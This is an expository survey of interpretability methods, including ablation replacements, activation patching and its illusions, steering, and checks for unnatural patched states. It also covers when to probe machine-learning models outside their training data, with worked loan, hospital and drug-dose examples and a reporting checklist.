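*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) proposes a way to tell which of a model's responses to a partly revealed image last once the image is complete. The method takes two versions of an image that differ in one respect, such as the background, and reveals both step by step from the same uninformative starting image. At each step it records the difference between the model's scores for the two versions. If the complete images get clearly different scores, earlier differences in the same direction count as evidence and those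 in the opposite direction count as contradiction. If the complete images get nearly the same score, every earlier difference counts as fragility.

In tests on photographs with altered backgrounds, changing only how they were revealed raised the total response by nearly 80%. The evidence barely changed, while fragility more than quadrupled. An analyst who looked only at the size of the response would have concluded that the background mattered much more. Lei You notes that the cause of fragility can't be determined from the measure alone, since it could be unrealistic inputs or just a prediction close to the borderline.

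### Switching off parts of a language model

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). In each layer, attention heads copy information between tokens, and an MLP block, a small network, processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to the token's list, which all later layers take as input. Researchers study what a component does by replacing its output, called its activation, and seeing how the prediction changes. Ablation switches the component off, and activation patching replaces its activation with the one it produced on another input.

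Ablating a component requires choosing a value to replace its output. Suppose the output has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and the loss is the squared difference between the replacement and the original value. The table gives the average loss for four replacements. The last column comes from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), which compared the four on the attention heads and MLP blocks of the language model GPT-2 small.

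| Replacement | Loss in the example | Optimised loss as a share of this loss, median component of GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 1 | 33.0% |
| Value from a random other input | 2 | 17.7% |
| Optimised constant | 1 | 100% |

In the example, zero is ten standard deviations from the usual value. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing even an irrelevant component can push relevant ones off-distribution, because later components all read the same list. In its experiments, zeroing required keeping more components to maintain performance. Replacing a value with its mean usually keeps it closer to normal, but a component that only outputs −1 or 1 never outputs their mean. A value taken from another input is one the component actually produced, but it can be inconsistent with the rest of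 the network's state.

Li and Janson separate two reasons why a replacement does damage. Deletion removes information about the input, while spoofing inserts wrong or contradictory information. To reduce spoofing, they choose the constant that does the least damage,

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(f_a(X), f(X)\big)\big],$$

where $f_a$ is the model with the component fixed at $a$. No replacement that ignores the input can do better, because its expected loss is an average over constants and an average can't be below the minimum. The optimised constant deletes just as much information as zero does. They therefore attribute the extra loss from zeroing, 89% of the total for the median component, to spoofing.

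The constant is chosen to minimise loss, so it may fall outside the range of values the component normally takes. It can also carry information that all examples of a task share, such as that the answer is a name. The choice of loss affects the result. *MIB* (2025), an interpretability benchmark, optimises the constant to predict the task's text, starting from the mean and taking up to 1,000 gradient steps, whereas Li and Janson try to match the original model's predictions, including its mistakes.

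### How the replacement changes the conclusion

Much of this research uses sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". In earlier work, researchers had found a circuit for the task, meaning a small part of the network that does most of the work. They tested it by ablating everything else and calculating how much of the model's preference for the right name remained:

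$$100 \times \frac{\text{preference for the right name after ablation}}{\text{preference for the right name before ablation}}.$$

The result was 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes. They used values from other sentences instead of means, cut single connections instead of whole components, or ablated at every token. Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. A score below 0% would mean that the circuit gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

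Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its true circuit was known. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information and breaks the program, but replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing, because the two values are identical. They conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of that task.

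Li and Janson found that how good the hand-built name circuit looks also depends on what replaces the removed parts. With optimised constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than the hand-built one. With the other replacements they tried, even circuits smaller than the hand-built one had 84% to 85% less loss.

The choice of replacement can also change where a fact seems to be stored. An established method adds random noise to the words "Eiffel Tower", restores a few components at a time, and records how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns. In GPT-2 XL, noise made the effect look more spread out across layers than an optimised constant did. Restoring five attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% with noise, while restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% with the constant. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was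 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant.

Which parts of a network are ablated together can matter more than what replaces them. Some attention heads are backups that act only when other heads fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to find them in GPT-2 small by ablating one head at a time. The AUC for telling backups from other heads was 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with values from other inputs, 0.699 with random noise and 0.753 with means. The paper's own method, which also accounts for the ablation of other heads, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across the four replacements.

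### Patching can switch on a dormant pathway

Researchers often patch only one direction in a component's activation, meaning one weighted combination of its numbers. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warn that this can activate a pathway the network normally doesn't use. In their toy network, an input $x$ produces the internal state $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3 = x$. The first unit doesn't affect the output, and the second is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

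Suppose the analyst patches from the input 5 into the input 1 along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The change in state between the two inputs is $\Delta = (4,0,4)$, and the patch adds only the part of it that lies along $v$:

$$(1,0,1) + (v\cdot\Delta)\,v = (1,0,1) + (2,2,0) = (3,2,1).$$

The output is now $2\cdot2+1=5$, as if the patch had transferred the signal, but the third unit still holds 1. The patch has carried the first unit's variation into the second unit, which is never active on real inputs.

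They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small when they patched activations between sentences with the two names in opposite order. Patching all the activations of one MLP block increased the model's preference for the right name by 8%, but patching a single learned direction in the same block reduced it by 46.7%. The reduction was only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers, so most of the effect depended on variation in the activations that normally has no influence.

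Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and consider such effects ordinary facts about how networks represent information. They applied the removal test to the toy network's third unit, which does carry the signal, and only 20% of the patch's effect remained. The same calculation gives 40% for the supposedly illusory direction, so the test ranks the two the wrong way round. Their calculation shortens the trimmed direction, and if the analyst restores its length to 1, both directions keep their full effect. Neither version of the test singles out the illusory direction in this example.

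The "correct" patch also puts the network in a state that no input produces. Copying 5 into the third unit gives $(1,0,5)$, but the first and third units agree on every input. The patch is harmless only because nothing later in the network uses the first unit.

Wu and colleagues also call the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patches in MLP blocks changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to such a signal, so one can matter even if it doesn't change the answer on its own. This is a fair defence of their measure, but it doesn't show that the dormant pathway is an error rather than a second representation.

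### When a part has more effect than the whole

The GPT-2 result has a general cause, according to Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*. If an analyst splits a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. In a linear network with output weights $w$, the largest effect of any single direction is

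$$\tfrac12\big(w\cdot\Delta + \|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\big).$$

In the toy network, $w = (0,2,1)$, so the maximum is about 8.3. A patch could therefore raise the output from 1 to 9.3, although the input it copies from gives an output of only 5.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), a common method, learns a direction by rewarding patches that produce the desired answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared it with copying the whole state at 18,221 places in six small language models. The learned direction moved the answer significantly further at 16,489 of them. At the last state before the output, its effect was typically 1.6 to 3 times that of replacing the entire input, depending on the model. When they changed only the training objective, to match the effect of replacing the input, the typical error was 3%. Most of the excess therefore came from the objective rather than the network.

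They recommend that researchers report any learned effect together with the effect of copying the whole state. If the learned effect is larger, the excess is not extra evidence about that place in the network. If copying the whole state has no effect, a learned effect there doesn't show that the network uses that place. They also recommend repeating the patch with the attention patterns frozen, since this removed 58% of the total excess.

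This comparison measures the size of an effect but can't identify the right direction. Makelov and colleagues had good independent evidence for another direction in GPT-2, yet copying it also had a larger effect than copying the whole state. The reference can also be unrealistic, because copying a whole state at one token combines it with other tokens' states from a different sentence, much as a splice combines parts of two images.

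### Checking whether patched states are natural

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that three common intervention methods, including distributed alignment search (DAS), all moved patched states away from their natural distribution. They call a shift harmless if it doesn't affect later layers and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, and they stress that the label depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

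One of their examples also applies to steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal state. The vector is often the difference between the average states of two classes. In a small constructed network, adding such a vector to an example of class B changes the prediction to class A. But in one of the two cases, it does so entirely through a unit that is inactive for every natural example of either class. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that the network normally produces the behaviour that way.

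As a check, they move the patched state to the nearest point in the convex hull of class A's natural states. The prediction then no longer changes, which they take as confirmation that the effect came from leaving the natural states. However, that nearest point is halfway between class A's only two natural states, and the network doesn't assign it to class A either. The check therefore has the same weakness as the hull test for input data.

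As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train DAS with a penalty on the distance between the patched state and an average of natural states that have the intended properties. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. They caution that the penalty lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't remove it. They advise researchers to report how far patched states diverge from natural ones and to test each patch in several contexts.

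*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, automates such checks. It calculates the Mahalanobis distance of each patched activation from normal ones and flags distances above 2. It labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in scores, and warns the user if more than 30% of the components get this label. Effect size is a crude criterion because a patch can also have a large effect through the usual pathways. The default distance threshold also needs care, because ordinary activations made up of 768 independent, normally distributed numbers are about 28 units from the mean, and an unadjusted cut-off of 2 would flag nearly all of them. Researchers can avoid this by setting the cut-off from held-out natural activations, as with input data.

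## When to probe outside the data on purpose

Freiesleben and König object to most explanations that extrapolate, but they accept probing outside the data for debugging and robustness checks. This suggests that, more generally, an analyst has good reason to probe there if the question is about the particular fitted function and either the inputs could occur in use or the function's form matters.

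Whether a probe is useful depends on the question. Suppose a hospital shuffles pregnancy status across patient records to learn which facts about patients are worth collecting. The shuffling creates records of pregnant men, and the model's predictions for them don't help, because the question is about patients rather than one fitted function. But those predictions do help if the hospital wants to know what its software does when a clerk ticks the wrong box.

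### Finding bugs

A bug belongs to one function, so a single bad output proves the bug exists, even if refitted models would return other numbers. If the hospital's model predicts a stay of −3 days for a pregnant man, nothing in the software prevents negative stays. The analyst still has to find out whether any realistic record triggers the same fault. If no test input produces a fault, the analyst has ruled out faults only for the inputs tried.

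*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an explanation can guide a repair only if a test could prove it wrong. An analyst who thinks the weight for pregnancy caused the negative predicted stay can predict how changing that weight will affect the output, then make the change and check. The repaired model also needs testing on ordinary inputs, because a component can do different things on different data. The paper cites a feature inside a chat model that seemed to control refusals when researchers used chat-formatted text, but not ordinary web text.

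### Testing robustness before the inputs shift

Testing a model on inputs that are outside its training data but likely to arrive later can provide evidence of future errors, if someone knows the correct answers. A hospital that expects older patients could test its model on records from a hospital that already treats them. If those records don't include outcomes, the first hospital can measure how much the model's predictions change, but not whether they are wrong.

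In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) reproduce an observed shift on older data with known outcomes. They point out that the same shift can have two kinds of cause. Suppose patients' average recorded age rises by ten years. If the patients really are older, their hospital stays will probably be longer, and the model should predict longer stays. If a software update has added ten years to every record, the stays haven't changed and the model's predictions shouldn't either. A test that only changes the age column can't distinguish the two. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the causes generally improved estimates of the model's current performance and of how much a repair would help.

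### Checking for a forbidden feature

Some rules forbid lenders from using a characteristic such as ethnicity at all. To check whether a model uses it, an analyst can change only the entry for ethnicity and see whether the prediction changes. A change at any input, even an impossible one, shows that the model uses that entry. To learn whether this affects real applicants, the analyst needs realistic inputs.

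Sometimes, too, only inputs from outside the training data can show which of two features a model uses. Lee and colleagues discuss a system that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish using the masculine word for "doctor". In their simplified training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that triggers the masculine form might respond to the profession, which would suggest bias, or to a man being mentioned, which would not. Every training sentence fits both explanations, so telling them apart requires a sentence from outside the data, such as one about a male nurse, which would be normal in use.

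A negative result is harder to interpret. Other features can stand in for the forbidden one, as in the census experiment where a network's predictions barely changed after it stopped responding to recorded sex. Sarpong and Commey also warn that a model may behave differently on artificial queries than in use, so a negative result on such queries is weak evidence of how the model behaves in use.

### Advising a rejected applicant

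A rejected loan applicant may want advice on what to change, or may want to contest the decision. Freiesleben and König use age to show that these purposes need different explanations. Nobody can become younger, so the advice should leave out age. But an applicant who would have received the loan at a different age may have grounds to claim discrimination.

Advising an applicant means probing the bank's model with altered versions of their application. The applicant may submit one of these, so such inputs can occur even if they resemble nothing in the training data. The model's output is then evidence of what the bank will decide, as long as the bank still uses the same model.

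Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, looks for advice that survives a change of model. Let $x_0$ be the rejected application, $h_1,\dots,h_n$ the models the bank might use, $c$ the cost of a change and $\delta$ the most the applicant can afford. The loss $\ell(h_i(x),1)$ falls as model $i$ gives the altered application $x$ a higher probability of approval. The method looks for

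$$x^* = \arg\min_{x:\; c(x_0,x)\le\delta}\; \max_{i}\; \ell\big(h_i(x),1\big),$$

which is the affordable change that most improves the lowest score from any model. It starts with equal weights on all models and finds the best change for the weighted average loss. It then gives more weight to the models that remain hardest to convince, and repeats.

There may be no change that every model accepts, either because the applicant's budget is too small or because no application is approved by all of them. In Jabbari's experiments on one synthetic and five real datasets, larger budgets generally helped, while requiring approval from more diverse models could reduce success substantially.

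Even when all the models accept a changed application, their agreement only predicts the bank's decision. It doesn't show that the applicant has become more likely to repay. The budget limits how much the application can change, but it doesn't by itself ensure that the new combination of values is realistic.

### Learning about the world

Off-data answers can't settle questions about nature. Suppose a drug trial tests doses up to 100 mg, and an analyst asks the fitted model about 200 mg. In world A, the benefit keeps rising with the dose. In world B, the drug becomes toxic above 150 mg. The two worlds are identical up to 100 mg, so they produce training data with the same distribution. Any given learning method is therefore equally likely to return a prediction $v$ in either world:

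$$P\big(f(200)=v \mid A\big) = P\big(f(200)=v \mid B\big).$$

By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses leaves their relative odds unchanged, so the prediction for 200 mg gives the analyst no reason to favour either world.

Outside the training data, the prediction depends on the learning method's inductive bias. A linear model would continue a rising trend, while a random forest would level off. If a pharmacologist has a good theory of how the drug behaves at high doses and builds it into the model, the prediction may well be right, but the evidence for it comes from the theory.

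More data from the same range doesn't help outside it. Rocha and colleagues trained small ReLU networks to reproduce $x^2$ between −3 and 3 on increasing numbers of points. The error fell almost tenfold because the bends in the fitted line moved to better places, while the number of bends barely changed. Outside the range, each network still extends its outermost straight piece. In sparse regions inside the support, a few examples provide some evidence, so the argument weakens gradually as data accumulate.

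Sarpong and Commey report that published applied papers have used attributions to claim that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. No standard attribution method supports this claim without strong extra assumptions, even within the data. A model's answer outside the data can still suggest an experiment. If equally accurate models make different predictions for a 200 mg dose, a trial at that dose would show which of them is wrong.

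### A young applicant with a long credit history

Suppose a bank has trained a model on 10,000 past applicants to predict the probability of default. Their ages average 45 years with a standard deviation of 10, their credit histories average 20 years with a standard deviation of 8, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. The bank wants to know what the model would predict for a 25-year-old with a 24-year credit history. In the United States, for example, a parent can add a child to an old credit card, and the card's full history may then appear in the child's file. The probe satisfies the rule because the question is about this model and the input could occur.

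The analyst first checks how far the input is from the data. Neither value is extreme on its own, but past applicants aged 25 typically had about 6 years of history, and none under 30 had more than 20. The input's Mahalanobis distance is 5.6, while 99% of real applicants would be within 3.0 if both features were normally distributed.

Next, the analyst compares the bank's model with others of similar accuracy. Let $a$ and $b$ be age and credit history, measured in standard deviations from their averages. The bank's logistic regression gives the log odds of default as $-2-0.4a-0.4b$, and suppose this is correct for the kinds of people in the data. A model could also use only age, with log odds of $-2-0.76a$, or only history, with $-2-0.76b$. Because the features are strongly correlated, either model's expected loss is less than 1% higher than that of the bank's model.

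| Applicant | Bank's model | Age only | History only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 45, 20-year history | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Aged 25, 6-year history | 38% | 38% | 34% |
| Aged 25, 24-year history | 20% | 38% | 8% |

The models' predictions are nearly the same for the two ordinary applicants but not for the unusual one. If the bank rejects everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, it would reject the unusual applicant using two of the models and accept them using the third.

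The analyst can report that the bank's model predicts a risk of 20% and would reject the application, because that describes the software. The model predicts a 38% risk for a young borrower with a short credit history and 20% for one with a long history, but the analyst should not report on that basis that a long history nearly halves a young borrower's risk. The other two models fit the data about equally well, and one predicts no effect while the other predicts a reduction of three quarters.

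Yousefzadeh and Cao recommend sending any case that requires excessive extrapolation to a human expert, along with how far it is from the data and in which features. Here, the combination of age and history would lead the reviewer to the parent's card. Without that card, the history might be 4 years. The three models would then predict between 38% and 40%, and the bank would have an ordinary case to decide.

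### Predicting off-data behaviour from ordinary inputs

The bank knew which combination to worry about, but often nobody knows which unfamiliar inputs a model will receive. Some researchers therefore try to predict a model's behaviour on such inputs from its internal workings on ordinary ones. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of parentheses.

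In a study by Li and colleagues, two rules fit the models' training data perfectly. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires every closing parenthesis to come after its opening partner. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()(", but only the counting rule accepts "())(". The training data contained no strings on which the rules disagree, so the researchers tested each model on 1,000 such strings to find out which rule it followed.

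The models differed in depth, number of attention heads, random seed and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). All were at least 99% accurate on ordinary strings. On the new strings, some followed the counting rule, others mostly followed the nesting rule, and another 18 looked only at the first symbol. Those 18 didn't use this shortcut on ordinary strings, where it would often have failed, so ordinary test data would never have revealed it.

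Li and colleagues then looked for attention heads that, on ordinary strings, pick out the positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones so far. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Of the models that mostly followed the rule, 68% had such a head.

In tests on held-out models, the head predicted the nesting rule with an AUC of 0.85. Depth, width and weight decay, which can be known without looking inside the model, predicted it better, with an AUC of 0.95. But when the held-out models had a combination of depth and weight decay missing from the fitting data, the AUC for these settings fell to 0.54, close to chance, while the head's was 0.73. Looking inside was therefore most useful when there was no record of similar models. A comparable head in 79 language models that turn statements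 into questions had an AUC of 0.76.

An attention head can predict a rule without helping the model follow it. When Li and colleagues forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, models with one type of head followed the nesting rule less, as expected, but models with another type followed it more. Accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average. An ablation on ordinary data can therefore miss a component that matters a lot on other data.

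The study had a simple task, known candidate rules and hundreds of models to compare, advantages that most analysts lack. Someone also had to run those models on the unfamiliar strings to find out what the heads predict. The method extends the results of off-data probes to new models, but it still requires such probes.

Several studies from 2026 attempt similar predictions on more realistic tasks. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) compares the circuits that an image classifier uses for each class in different styles of picture, such as photographs and sketches. The resulting score is high if circuits for the same class are similar across styles and circuits for different classes are not. Across 48 models, the score's rank correlation with accuracy on an unseen style was 0.88, compared with 0.73 for ordinary validation accuracy.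 But the method needs several known styles, and with only one the correlation was about 0.4 to 0.5.

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) measured how tightly a network compresses the images of each class internally. Networks that compress too much tend to do poorly on new kinds of objects, even after fitting a new final layer. When the researchers used this measure to choose between two published versions of the same network, they were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), compared with 37% when choosing the version with the better ImageNet accuracy. But for corrupted versions of familiar images, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

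Results for language models are weaker. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tried to predict whether a model's verdicts on code were right when the programming language changed. For one model, a signal from the part of its internal state that controls the verdict had an AUC 0.04 higher than the best alternative without causal information. The advantage didn't extend consistently to a second model or to a change of benchmark. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) set up a contest to predict whether a model that solves a maths problem will also solve altered versions of it. Their two starting methods were right 58% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

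These methods can help an analyst choose a model or decide what to test. They predict a general tendency or the reliability of an answer, so they can't give the correct risk for the 25-year-old with the long credit history.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. Among other things, it asks for the exact output under study, the grouping of features, the distribution of artificial inputs, the random seeds and the method's known weaknesses. For a probe outside the data, a report should also state:

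- the question, and whether it is about the fitted function or about the world;
- the version of the model, since retraining can change the answer;
- how the analyst created the inputs, and why they could occur or why the function's form matters;
- how far the inputs are from the data, by what measure and in which features, with ordinary held-out examples for comparison;
- what other models of similar accuracy predict for the same inputs and for ordinary ones, and how many models of which types the analyst tried;
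- whether correct answers exist for these inputs, and where they come from.

In the loan case, the bank should report its model's prediction of 20% along with the three models' range of 8% to 38%. It should also report how far the applicant's data are from those of past applicants, and that it has no repayment records for anyone similar.
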